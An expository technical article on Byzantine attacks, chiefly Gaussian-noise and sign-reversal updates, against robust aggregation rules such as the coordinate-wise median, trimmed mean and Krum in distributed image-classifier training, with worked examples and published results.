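# Gaussian and inverse-sign attacks on robust aggregation in distributed image classification

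## How machines train a classifier together, and what a dishonest one can send

In distributed image classification, many machines train one image-recognising model together. Each machine, or node, holds some of the labelled images and uses them to compute an update, which is a proposed change to the model. It sends the update to a server or to other nodes, which combine the updates they receive, usually by averaging them. This speeds up training and lets phones, hospitals or companies contribute to a shared model without handing over their images.

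Distributed training relies on every node sending what it actually computed. Faulty hardware, a software bug or an intruder can break that assumption. Researchers call a node that may send anything *Byzantine*, a term from fault-tolerant computing, and a node that follows the procedure *honest*. Two of the simplest attacks are to send random noise (the Gaussian attack) and to send an honest update with its sign reversed (the inverse-sign attack). Robust aggregation is the study of how to combine updates so that training still yields a usable classifier.

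### One round with a server

A classifier has a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which form a vector w of length d. A loss function measures how wrong the classifier's answers are on a set of labelled images. The gradient of the loss is another vector of length d. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, set out the distributed version as a loop:

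1. The server sends the current parameters w to all n nodes.
2. Each honest node computes the gradient of the loss on its own images and sends it back. Each Byzantine node sends any vector it likes.
3. The server applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns the n received vectors into a single vector G.
4. The server replaces w with w − ηG, where η is a small number called the learning rate, and the next round begins.

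In many experiments, each honest node computes its gradient on a small random batch of images. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) used batches of 32 images over 500 rounds for its handwritten-digit task. Because the batches differ, honest gradients scatter around the true gradient, and the server has to distinguish this scatter from sabotage without seeing the nodes' images.

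The usual threat model assumes powerful attackers. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) assume that the Byzantine nodes know the aggregation rule, can read the vectors of all the other nodes and can coordinate among themselves, but that the server is reliable. The Gaussian attack needs almost none of these abilities, and the inverse-sign attack doesn't need all of them.

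### The same task without a server

Decentralised training has no server, and each node keeps its own model. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a cycle in which each node improves its model on its own data, sends the whole parameter vector to its neighbours, and receives theirs. The node then runs an aggregation rule on the vectors it has received.

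Networks differ in which nodes count as neighbours. Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning*, simulated 20 nodes with eight neighbours each. Under the defence they propose, a node's new model is one fifth its own model and four fifths a weighted average of the neighbours' models that pass the defence's filters. *FedSharp* (2026) arranges the nodes in a one-way ring, where they act in turn. Each node sends its updated model to a fixed number of successors and stores the latest models from the same number of predecessors.

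The Byzantine fraction now varies from node to node. If two of 20 nodes are Byzantine, they make up 10% of the network, but 25% of a node's neighbours if it has eight neighbours and both are among them. Training also produces one model per honest node, so an experimenter must decide whether to report the models' average accuracy or the accuracy of the worst one, which is a stricter measure.

Whether nodes send gradients or whole models doesn't depend on whether there is a server. *RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method in which nodes send whole models to a server. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) has 150 nodes and no server, yet its reversal attack acts on gradients. For honest nodes, the two choices can be equivalent. If all of them start from the same w and take one step, the average of the models w − ηgᵢ is exactly w − η times the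 average gradient. The choice matters a great deal for an attacker, because sending a negated gradient amounts to one step uphill, while sending a negated model discards everything learned so far.

### The images and how experimenters divide them

Most of these experiments use MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 is harder, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Both have ten classes, so random guessing is right about 10% of the time, and an accuracy near 10% means that the attack has made the model no better than guessing. Xie and colleagues, however, scored CIFAR-10 by top-3 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the model's three best guesses, so random guessing scores about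 30%.

How the images are divided among the nodes matters as much as which images are used. In an independent and identically distributed (IID) split, every node gets a random sample of the whole collection, so honest gradients agree up to sampling error and an outlier is suspicious. In a non-IID split, the nodes hold different mixtures of images. Li and colleagues tested both on MNIST with 20 nodes, first with a random even split and then with one in which each pair of nodes held the images of a single digit. In the second split, when four Byzantine nodes take two digits out of training, no defence can raise accuracy above about 80%. With eight Byzantine nodes, the limit is about 60%.

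A more adjustable method draws each node's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard source of random proportions, whose parameter a sets how uneven they are. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) uses this method on MNIST and calls a = 1 highly heterogeneous and a = 5 mildly heterogeneous.

### Five ways to combine the updates

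The *average* adds the received vectors and divides by n. The other common rules are designed to limit the influence of a few extreme vectors.

- The *coordinate-wise median* handles each parameter separately: it sorts the n received values for that parameter and takes the middle one.
- The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* also sorts the values for each parameter, discards a fraction β at each end and averages the rest.
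- The *geometric median* is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the received vectors. No closed formula gives it, so software approaches it step by step.
- *Krum* gives each received vector a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbours, where b is the assumed number of Byzantine nodes. It returns the vector with the lowest score. *MultiKrum* averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors.

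For example, suppose five nodes train a model with two parameters. Four are honest, and their gradients average (3, −6). The fifth, which has access to this average, sends it multiplied by −10.

| | First parameter | Second parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Node A | 1 | −8 |
| Node B | 2 | −2 |
| Node C | 4 | −6 |
| Node D | 5 | −8 |
| Node E (Byzantine) | −30 | 60 |
| Average of all five | −3.6 | 7.2 |
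| Coordinate-wise median of all five | 2 | −6 |

The average has the wrong sign in both columns, so the server would step in exactly the wrong direction. The median of each column stays among the honest values. The first column sorts as −30, 1, 2, 4, 5, so its median is 2, and the second sorts as −8, −8, −6, −2, 60, so its median is −6. No node sent the resulting vector (2, −6), which takes its first entry from B and its second from C. Krum, set to expect one Byzantine node, would return C's whole vector, (4, −6).

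Xie and colleagues proved that as long as fewer than half the values are Byzantine, the median lies between the smallest and the largest honest value, however large the false values are. False values can still move the median within that interval. The four honest nodes alone have median (3, −7), so node E moved both entries towards its own side. An attacker can exploit that movement round after round with a small, well-placed reversal.

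Krum ignores the most distant vectors in each score to block an attack that defeats a simpler rule, which returns the received vector closest to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding nodes are enough for this attack. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of all the vectors away from the honest ones, and the other sends that centre, which the simpler rule then selects. Searching for the tightest group of n − b vectors is also robust against remote vectors, but it takes a lot of computation, since 20 nodes with six Byzantine ones already give 38,760 groups to compare. Krum needs only the pairwise distances. However, it requires 2b + 2 < n, which allows at most eight Byzantine nodes out of 20, and unlike the median and the geometric median, it needs a value for b in advance.

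More recent theory compares rules on a single scale. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define the robustness coefficient of a rule as the largest value, over all possible inputs and all choices of which n − b vectors are honest, of this ratio:

(squared distance from the rule's output to the honest average) ÷ (mean squared distance of the honest vectors from their own average)

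For the plain average, the ratio of the error to the disagreement among honest nodes has no upper limit. For any rule, it can reach at least b/(n − 2b), which is 0.75 with six Byzantine nodes among 20. For the same numbers, their bounds put the worst-case ratio between 1.8 and 10.2 for Krum, which they define with one more neighbour than the 2017 version, and between 3 and 7.8 for MultiKrum when it averages 14 vectors. These intervals overlap, so they don't show which is safer in the worst case, although practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum for its results. A "robust" rule guarantees a small error only relative to the disagreement among honest nodes, and non-IID data increase that disagreement.

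### What the Byzantine nodes send

The Gaussian attack comes in two forms. In the first, the node does no training and sends pure noise:

v = z, with each entry of z drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Xie and colleagues set σ to 200, and Li and colleagues set it to 10,000. Dong and colleagues drew the variance at random. For this attack, an attacker needs to know only how many entries the vector has.

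In the second form, the node computes its honest update u, adds Gaussian noise z, and sends v = u + z. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues added such noise to whole models, with mean 0.1 and σ = 0.1 (their text also gives 0.1 as the variance, which would make σ about 0.32). The node must now train properly before it adds the noise, but it still needs no information about the others. The non-zero mean matters because it pushes every parameter in the same direction each time. If two of eight received models carry this noise, the plain average of the eight shifts by 0.025 in every parameter, while the random part has a standard deviation of only about 0.018 for σ = 0.1.

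The inverse-sign attack multiplies an honest vector by a negative number:

v = −c · u, with c > 0

Here u can be the node's own update, which requires only the attacker's own data, or the average of all honest updates, which requires reading the other nodes' messages or estimating them well. The two are close when the data is IID, because a node's own gradient is then a noisy estimate of the average, but they can point in quite different directions when the data is non-IID.

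Papers use attack names inconsistently, which can mislead anyone comparing results. Li and colleagues use "sign-flipping" for sending −4 times the node's own message, while Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues use it for sending −1 times the whole model. Dong and colleagues call −100 times the node's own gradient a "reverse attack". The "omniscient" attack of Xie and colleagues sends the sum of all honest gradients times −10²⁰. Reversing the honest average is often called "inner product manipulation". *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* uses c = 1 by default for this attack, and Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues test c = 0.5 and c = 100. Some authors use "bit-flip" for plain negation, but Xie and colleagues flipped four of the bits that store a number, in scattered entries of the gradients. "Gaussian attack" covers both pure and added noise.

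A claim that a rule "withstands sign-flipping" means little unless the reader knows c, u and the Byzantine fraction. Some recent experimenters choose the attack size by searching for the one that does the most damage. Gaucher and colleagues, who still include Gaussian noise among their tests, do this for each attack.

### What each attack does to the average

Let every honest node send the same gradient g, and let b of the n nodes send −c·g. The honest nodes contribute (n − b)g to the sum and the Byzantine nodes −cb·g, so the average is

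((n − b) − cb)/n · g

For 20 nodes, six of them Byzantine, and c = 1, the average is (14 − 6)g/20 = 0.4g. This still points in the right direction, so training continues at 40% of the normal step size, and a larger learning rate would compensate. The average reaches zero when c = (n − b)/b, here 14/6 or about 2.33, and with a larger c each round increases the loss. This threshold depends only on the Byzantine fraction. It is 9 when a tenth of the nodes are Byzantine, 4 when a fifth are, and 1 when half are. Plain negation (c = 1) by a minority can therefore shrink the average but not reverse it.

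Real honest gradients scatter around g, which adds some noise to these figures without changing them on average. With that allowance, the formula shows how different the published set-ups are:

| Attack | Byzantine nodes | Average the server computes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, −4 × own gradient | 4 of 20 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues, −4 × own gradient | 8 of 20 | −1.0g |
| Dong and colleagues, −100 × own gradient | 2 of 10 | −19.2g |
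| Xie and colleagues, −10²⁰ × honest sum | 6 of 20 | about −4 × 10²⁰ g |

In the first row, a fifth of the nodes use a factor of −4, which is exactly the threshold, so the honest signal cancels and the server is left with sampling noise.

If b nodes send independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, their sum has standard deviation σ√b, and dividing by n leaves noise of standard deviation σ√b/n in every coordinate of the average. For σ = 200 and six nodes of 20, that is 200 × 2.449/20, or about 24.5. The honest nodes still contribute 0.7g to the average, but most entries of a gradient are far smaller than 1, so the noise swamps them. With the learning rate of 0.1 that Xie and colleagues used on MNIST, one round moves each parameter by a random amount of about 2.4. Over 500 rounds, the noise alone would move a parameter about 55 units from its starting value. The noise has no preferred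 direction, so in principle a tiny learning rate and a great many rounds would average it away, but no positive learning rate can fix an average that points uphill.

All this assumes that the attacker follows a fixed recipe. A single node that may send numbers of any size, and that knows what the others have sent, can do better and pick the average outright. Blanchard and colleagues give the construction. To make the average equal some target vector U, the node sends

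v = nU − (sum of the other n − 1 vectors)

The sum of all n vectors is then nU, and the average is U. In the five-node example, the honest gradients add up to (12, −24). To make the server's average (100, 100), node E sends (488, 524). To stop training, it sets U to zero and sends (−12, 24). An attacker who only wants to ruin the model doesn't need to know the honest gradients, because one very large vector is enough.

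Unequal weights don't help, because the same proof covers every weighted sum in which each node has a non-zero weight. The attacker only has to divide by its own weight. To set the attacker's weight to zero, the server would have to know which node to exclude.

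## The first tests, with very large noise and very large reversals

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum in March 2017, in a paper that contained proofs but no experiments. Experiments followed that December in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), which compared Krum with plain averaging under two attacks. In one, Byzantine nodes sent Gaussian noise. In the other, they sent a good estimate of the gradient with its sign reversed, multiplied by a large factor.

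### What Krum guarantees, and what it costs

In the proofs, a rule is resilient if its average output points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient and its output does not vary too much. Krum meets this definition only when the true gradient is long compared with the scatter of the honest ones. For 20 nodes with six Byzantine, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the true gradient to be more than 14.4 times as long as the typical error of a single honest gradient. That error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so if it equals the gradient's length at 32 images per batch, the guarantee needs about 6,700 images per batch. Towards the end of training, the true gradient approaches zero and the condition fails, so the proof guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat.

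The experiments used MNIST and spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not. Krum kept learning when a third of the nodes were Byzantine, while averaging broke down, but it lagged far behind averaging when no nodes were Byzantine. One reviewer of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* voted against the paper for this reason, arguing that only someone certain of facing an attack by a third of the nodes would accept such a loss of accuracy.

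Krum is slow because it returns one node's gradient and discards the rest. In the comparison that troubled the reviewer, each node used batches of three images, so each Krum update used a gradient from only three images, while averaging used every node's batch. The paper also tested larger batches, but another reviewer pointed out that it reported the error at round 500. Even with 100 images per batch, Krum's updates had used only 50,000 images by then, less than one pass through MNIST's training set, so the test measured early progress but not final accuracy.

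MultiKrum recovers much of the lost speed by averaging several vectors. The 2017 preprint sketched a proof only for a slow version of MultiKrum that reruns Krum after each pick. It left the faster version, which ranks the vectors once, unproven. In 2026, Bareilles and colleagues proved that MultiKrum is robust.

### Twenty gradients, six of them false

Xie and colleagues ran a wider comparison in 2018. Their MNIST classifier had two hidden layers of 128 units and 118,282 parameters in total. Twenty nodes sent gradients, and they averaged each result over ten runs. The Gaussian attack and the reversal each replaced six of the 20 gradients with false ones. For each of the first 1,000 parameters, the bit-flip attack flipped four bits in one of the 20 received numbers.

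The comparison included two other rules. The *medoid* is the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others. The *mean around the median* averages, for each parameter, the n − b values closest to the median. A few months later, *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) tested the trimmed mean and a new rule, also called Phocas, against the same attacks. The new rule averages the n − b values closest to the trimmed mean.

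| Rule | Gaussian noise, σ = 200 | Honest sum × −10²⁰ | Flipped bits in single entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Medoid | Converged, among the slowest | Failed | Failed |
| Krum | Converged, among the slowest | Slower, same final accuracy | Failed |
| MultiKrum | Slightly slower | Small gap | Failed |
| Geometric median | No visible effect | Bad solution | Failed |
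| Coordinate-wise median | Slightly slower | Bad solution | Held |
| Mean around the median | No visible effect | No visible effect | Held |
| Trimmed mean | Slightly slower | Bad solution | Held |
| Phocas | No visible effect | No visible effect | Held |

Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Both papers present accuracy as curves. For the reversal, their results sections report that the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean converged to bad solutions, but their discussion sections report only that larger variance slowed these rules down. Either way, the reversal hurt both rules much more than the noise did.

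Krum was slow here too, even without an attack. Its 500 steps used the gradients of 500 × 32 = 16,000 images, about a quarter of the training set, while averaging used 320,000, more than five passes through the set. The gap in speed narrowed when Xie and colleagues increased the batch size, which is consistent with sampling error being the cause.

### Why large noise barely moves the median

Consider a single parameter. The 14 honest values scatter around the true gradient with a standard deviation s, normally far below 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 200. A noise value therefore almost never lands among the honest values. It lands far above or far below them, with equal chance. The median of 20 values is the midpoint of the 10th and 11th in order, so all that matters is how many of the six noise values fall on each side. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the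 possibilities are these:

| Noise values below and above | Probability | Honest values on either side of the median | Average shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 3 | 31% | 7th and 8th | 0 |
| 4 and 2, or 2 and 4 | 47% | 6th and 7th, or 8th and 9th | 0.18s down or up |
| 5 and 1, or 1 and 5 | 19% | 5th and 6th, or 9th and 10th | 0.36s down or up |
| 6 and 0, or 0 and 6 | 3% | 4th and 5th, or 10th and 11th | 0.56s down or up |

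Upward and downward shifts are equally likely, so they cancel over many parameters and many rounds, leaving only extra variance. The median's total error has a standard deviation of about 0.4s, compared with about 0.27s for the median of 20 honest values. Each step is therefore about one and a half times as noisy, which is consistent with the slightly slower convergence in the experiments.

The same six vectors leave noise of standard deviation 24.5 in the plain average. If s is 0.01, the median's error is about 0.004, some 6,000 times smaller. Increasing the noise doesn't help the attacker, because a value of 10,000 shifts the median no more than a value of 200 when both lie above the honest range. The cancellation requires noise with mean zero. Some later tests on serverless networks use noise with a positive mean, which falls above the honest values more often than below them.

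The geometric median benefits from a similar cancellation. It is the point where all the received vectors pull with equal strength and the pulls balance. Six random vectors in 118,282 dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so their combined pull is only √6, or about 2.4, times the pull of one vector, and its direction changes every round.

### Why a large reversal moves it

The reversal puts all six false values on the same side of the honest ones, for every parameter and in every round. Noise does this for only 3% of parameters, and half of those shifts help. Under the reversal, the median's shift of 0.56s always opposes the honest sum. The median therefore points uphill on average wherever the true gradient's entry is smaller than about 0.5s. Small batches make s large, so this can apply to most of the model.

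Trimming doesn't solve the problem, because a trimmed mean that discards six values at each end removes the six false values but also the six honest values at the opposite end. The remaining eight honest values are shifted by about 0.65s on average, slightly more than the median. The six false vectors all pull the geometric median in one direction. If the honest vectors scatter in nearly perpendicular directions, the geometric median must move by about 0.47 times their typical distance from the centre before their pull balances that of the false vectors.

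The mean around the median avoids the median's error because it uses the median only to find the centre. Shifting that centre by half a standard deviation does not change which 14 values are closest to it when the other six are extremely far away. Those 14 are the honest values, and the rule returns their average. MultiKrum and Phocas exclude the false vectors in much the same way. All three rules require b as an input, and Xie and colleagues attribute the strong results of MultiKrum and the mean around the median to that extra information.

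Computer arithmetic may have contributed to some of the failures. In exact arithmetic, the medoid should survive this reversal, because the total distance is about 6D for an honest vector and 14D for a false one, where D is the distance between an honest vector and a false one. But the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the square of a number near 10²⁰ exceeds it. A program that squares such numbers to compute distances can get an infinite total for every vector and choose among them arbitrarily.

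Xie and colleagues still recommended the coordinate-wise median for most applications because it takes little computation, needs no value for b, and fails only against an attacker who knows all the honest gradients, which they considered hard to achieve in practice. Any false values just outside the honest range would shift the median as far as reversals scaled by 10²⁰, which is why much smaller reversals also work.

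### Corrupting single parameters

The bit-flip attack flips four bits in each number it alters. In a 32-bit number, the 32nd bit holds the sign, and the 30th and 31st are the highest bits of the exponent. If the number's absolute value is between about 10⁻¹⁹ and 2, flipping these three bits reverses its sign and multiplies its absolute value by 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The fourth flipped bit makes only a minor change.

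A rule that handles each parameter separately can tolerate one false value among 20. Krum, however, returns a whole vector, and with 1,000 corrupted entries spread over 20 nodes, every vector contains some of them. Xie and colleagues varied Krum's assumed number of Byzantine nodes and found that it failed at every setting they tried.

The first tests also included a random version, the gambler attack. The parameters are divided among 20 servers, and on one of them the attack multiplies each received number by −10²⁰ with a probability of 0.05%. This corrupts about 59 numbers per round and leaves, on average, only one node's vector intact. The coordinate-wise median and the mean around the median withstood the attack, as did the trimmed mean and Phocas in the later paper.

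The mean around the median, however, failed when the experimenters set b to 2. It then averages 18 of the 20 values, so three false values for the same parameter are enough for one to enter the average. The probability of this is under 0.1% per round, but over 500 rounds it should happen in about one run in three, and one value that large ruins the model. The median would fail only with at least ten false values for one parameter, which is practically impossible at this rate.

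### What Yin and colleagues proved

Yin and colleagues asked how close a robust rule can come to the best possible accuracy. Suppose n nodes hold N images each and a fraction α of the nodes are Byzantine. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, gradient descent ends within this distance of the best parameters:

- with the coordinate-wise median: α/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N
- with the trimmed mean: α/√N + 1/√(nN)

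The first term is the error caused by Byzantine nodes, and the second is the sampling error from nN images. No algorithm can improve on their sum. The median has an extra term, 1/N, because skewness in the gradients makes the median differ from the mean. If 20 nodes share MNIST's 60,000 training images and six are Byzantine, the three terms are about 0.0055, 0.0041 and 0.0003, so the extra term adds little.

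The theorems hold whatever the Byzantine nodes send, but they assume that the images are IID across the nodes, that the loss is smooth, and that every honest node computes its gradient on all its images in every round. The median also requires honest gradients with bounded variance and skewness. The trimmed mean requires a stronger condition, sub-exponential tails, which makes very large honest values extremely rare, and its trimming fraction β must be at least α. The rates above also require a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural network losses don't have this shape, so for them the theorems guarantee only reaching a point where the gradient is small.

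These conditions explain how a rule with a nearly optimal rate can fail in the experiments. The scatter s is about ten times larger with batches of 32 images than with all 3,000 images on a node, and the one-sided shift grows with it. The median's theorem also limits the number of parameters d, because it requires a sum to stay below one half, and one term of that sum is at least √(d/(n(1 − α))). With 118,282 parameters and 14 honest nodes out of 20, that term exceeds 90, so the theorem doesn't cover this network.

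*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that if the gradients' covariance is bounded but the skewness or tail conditions are dropped, the error of both rules can exceed the optimum by a factor of √d. For the MNIST network, √d is 344.

In *Phocas*, Xie and colleagues proved bounds that need fewer assumptions and don't grow with d when the total variance V of an honest gradient stays fixed. With six Byzantine nodes among 20 and b set to six, the expected squared error is at most 3.1V for the trimmed mean, 22V for Phocas and 444V for Krum. Yet the trimmed mean failed under the large reversal, while Phocas and Krum withstood it. Each bound covers the worst attack on its rule, and a vector of size 10²⁰ is far from the worst attack on Krum.

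### How much an oversized attack can show

A noise vector with 118,282 entries and σ = 200 has a length of 68,800, give or take 140. An honest gradient for such a network is normally thousands of times shorter. A server that discarded every vector longer than 1,000 and averaged the rest would have removed all six false vectors in both the noise and reversal attacks and matched the best rules in the comparison. A rule's success against these attacks is therefore weak evidence that it could resist an attacker that sends vectors of plausible length.

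Failing these tests is more informative than passing them, because a rule that breaks under such a crude attack can hardly be called robust. The tests also resemble real malfunctions. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point number can turn an entry of 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶, and a rule that ignores such values is useful even with no attacker.

Yin and colleagues showed on MNIST that moderate values can also do serious damage. Their Byzantine nodes computed gradients on false labels, replacing each digit y with 9 − y, so the updates were not unusually large. With 5% of the nodes doing this, the accuracy of a simple linear classifier under averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. The coordinate-wise median kept it at 87.2%. This is better evidence for the median than its resistance to large noise, although the Byzantine fraction was only a sixth of that in the tests by Xie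 and colleagues.

Researchers still used Gaussian noise as a test in 2026, but with no standard variance. Searching for the most damaging noise size, as Gaucher and colleagues did, adds little against the coordinate-wise median once the noise is clearly outside the range of honest values. The search matters more against rules that exclude distant values, such as Krum and the mean around the median, because smaller noise can be mistaken for honest values and enter the result.

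## Small reversed updates that shift the median

The false gradients in the 2018 tests were so long that a limit on length would have removed them. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) had Byzantine nodes send the average of the honest gradients multiplied by a negative number as small in magnitude as −0.1. This vector is normally shorter than the honest gradients, so an upper limit on length would not remove it, and it broke both Krum and the coordinate-wise median.

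### Direction instead of distance

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when the angle between the vectors is less than 90 degrees and negative when the angle is greater. If the true gradient is g and the server's aggregation rule returns G, a small step of size η changes the loss by about −η times the inner product of g and G. A negative inner product therefore means the step increases the loss.

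Xie and colleagues require that the inner product of the true gradient g and an aggregation rule's average output not be negative. Attacks that try to make it negative are called *inner product manipulation*. Most earlier proofs limited the distance between a rule's output and the honest average, which guarantees the right direction only when the gradient is large enough. If the output can lie up to 2 units from the honest average, a gradient of length 10 is safe, but one of length 1 can be reversed exactly. Krum's guarantee on direction also holds only for large enough gradients.

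The test is a low bar. A rule that returns zero in every round passes it, although the model never changes.

### Twenty-five nodes on CIFAR-10

The experiments used 25 nodes, batches of 50 images and a small five-layer image-recognition network. The attack began only after the model had made some progress. In every round, it replaced 12 randomly chosen gradients if the server used the median and 11 if it used Krum, the most that each rule allows with 25 nodes. Every replacement was −c times the average of the remaining honest gradients.

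| Rule | c = −10 | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median, 12 of 25 Byzantine | Held | Stalled | Failed | Not tested | Not tested | Failed |
| Krum, 11 of 25 Byzantine | Not tested | Not tested | Failed | Failed | Failed | Held |

With c = 0 the false vectors are all zeros, and with c = −10 they exaggerate the honest average instead of reversing it. The paper plots its results as curves averaged over ten runs and gives no final accuracies.

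### How far one-sided values push the median

Six false values below 14 honest ones lower the median by about 0.56s, where s is the standard deviation of the honest values. With 15 honest values, the median of all 21 is the fifth smallest honest value. If the honest values are normally distributed, this is on average 0.52s below their mean μ, so the median has the wrong sign on average when μ is between 0 and 0.52s.

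The same reasoning works for any Byzantine fraction β when there are many nodes. Half of all values lie below the median. The false values make up β of the total, so honest values supply the other 1/2 − β, out of an honest share of 1 − β. The median therefore sits at this quantile of the honest values:

(1/2 − β) / (1 − β)

| Byzantine fraction β | Quantile of the honest values | Shift for normal values | Honest nodes that must have the right sign |
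| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.444 | 0.14s | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.32s | 63% |
| 0.3 | 0.286 | 0.57s | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.97s | 83% |

The last column is 1 minus the quantile, which equals 1/(2(1 − β)). If the fraction of honest nodes that agree on the correct sign for a parameter is smaller than this, the attacker can give the median the wrong sign.

The inner product for the whole vector is the sum of μ² − k|μ|s over all parameters, where k is the shift from the table. A few parameters with large gradients can therefore keep the inner product positive even when the median reverses the sign of most of the others.

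In the experiment with 12 Byzantine nodes among 25, the median can fall to the smallest of the 13 honest values, which for normal values lies 1.67s below their mean. Xie and colleagues state a theorem for cases like this, where honest nodes outnumber Byzantine ones by one. With h honest nodes, the attacker can make the inner product negative if every entry of the gradient is smaller than σ/√(h − 1), where σ is a lower bound on the standard deviation of each entry. For 13 honest nodes that limit is 0.29σ, which is much stricter than 1.67s.

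However, the theorem is missing a necessary condition on the shape of the distribution. Suppose an entry is 0 in 99% of batches and 1 in the rest. Its mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.1, so the mean is below the threshold of 0.029. Yet no attack can make the median negative, because the median can't leave the range of honest values and none of those are negative. Rare large values break the proof, but the conclusion still holds for normally distributed values.

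### Why the false values can be small

The false values don't have to lie outside the honest range. When 12 identical false values sit among 13 honest ones, the median is the false value itself, unless all 13 honest values lie on the same side of it. In that case the median is the nearest honest value. For a parameter with μ = 0.2s, this gives:

| c | False value | Average output of the median | Plain average of all 25 |
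| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 2s | 1.7s | 1.06s |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10s |
| 0.1 | −0.02s | −0.02s | 0.09s |
| 1 | −0.2s | −0.2s | 0.01s |
| 10 | −2s | −1.4s | −0.86s |
| 10²⁰ | −2 × 10¹⁹ s | −1.5s | about −10¹⁹ s |

This agrees with the experiments, in which the median moves in the right direction at c = −10, does not move at c = 0 and moves in the wrong direction at both positive values of c. It also suggests that plain averaging handles small reversals well, since the average keeps the right sign until c reaches 13/12, or about 1.08.

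Small reversed updates shift the median less when fewer nodes are Byzantine. If six of 21 nodes are Byzantine, the median equals the false value only when at least five honest values lie on each side of it. For μ = 0.2s and c = 0.1, the median's output averages close to zero, so the attack stalls this parameter but doesn't reverse it. Reaching the full shift of 0.52s requires a larger c.

Xie and colleagues also explain why the median did well in Yin and colleagues' false-label test. Gradients computed on wrong labels probably fall on both sides of the honest values, so many cancel out.

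### Later rounds and larger batches

The true gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum of the loss, where the gradients from all the training images cancel. Gradients from single images still point in different directions, so the scatter s shrinks more slowly unless the model comes to fit every image. As the model improves, the ratio μ/s therefore falls and more parameters drop below the threshold at which the median changes sign, which makes it easier for an attack to stop further progress.

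Larger batches help by reducing s, but only slowly, because s is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Suppose a parameter has μ = 0.05s with batches of 50 images. To shrink s until μ = 0.52s, each node would need batches about 108 times as large, or 5,400 images. If 21 nodes share CIFAR-10's training images, each has only about 2,400. Momentum, in which a node sends a running average of its gradients over many rounds, reduces the scatter without larger batches.

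### Why Krum chooses the copies

Krum scores each vector by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and returns the vector with the lowest score. Identical false vectors are one another's nearest neighbours, which lowers their scores. Xie and colleagues give a one-parameter example with six honest values (0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5) and three false values of −0.1, in which Krum counts the four nearest neighbours. Each false value is at distance zero from the other two and at distances of 0.1 and 0.12 from the nearest two honest values, so its score is 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the value 0, so Krum returns −0.1.

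In the 25-node experiment, Krum counts 12 neighbours. Each false vector has ten copies at distance zero, so only two honest vectors add to its score. Let L be the length of the honest average and D the typical distance of an honest gradient from it. If the honest gradients scatter in nearly perpendicular directions, the scores are about

- 2((1 + c)²L² + D²) for a false vector
- 24D² for an honest vector, or less if false vectors are among its nearest neighbours

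Krum then returns a false vector whenever (1 + c)L is less than about 3.3D. If D equals L, the attack works for any c up to about 2.3. If D is three times L, which can easily happen with small batches, it works for c up to almost 9. With six Byzantine nodes among 20, each false vector has only five copies, and the limit on (1 + c)L drops to about 1.6D.

The theorem in *Fall of Empires* covers much less than the experiment showed. It requires more than 2(c + 2)²/c² + 2 honest nodes, which is 20 for c = 1 and 884 for c = 0.1, but Krum also failed in the experiment, which had only 14.

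### A shift that hides among the honest values

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), published a few weeks earlier, describes a related attack that doesn't reverse the updates. For each parameter, all Byzantine nodes send the same value, the honest mean plus z standard deviations, with z small enough for the value to pass as honest. They estimate the mean and standard deviation from updates they compute honestly themselves, so they don't need to read other nodes' messages. In this case the updates are model parameters after local training.

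To choose z, the attacker calculates how many honest values must lie beyond the false one to make it the median. With 24 Byzantine nodes among 50, a majority is 26, so two honest values must lie further out. Baruch and colleagues set z at the point below which 48/50, or 96%, of a normal distribution lies, which gives z = 1.75. But only 26 of the values are honest, and the chance that at least two of them lie beyond that point is about 28%. Using 24/26 instead gives z = 1.43 and a chance of about 60%. The experiments used z values of at most 1.5.

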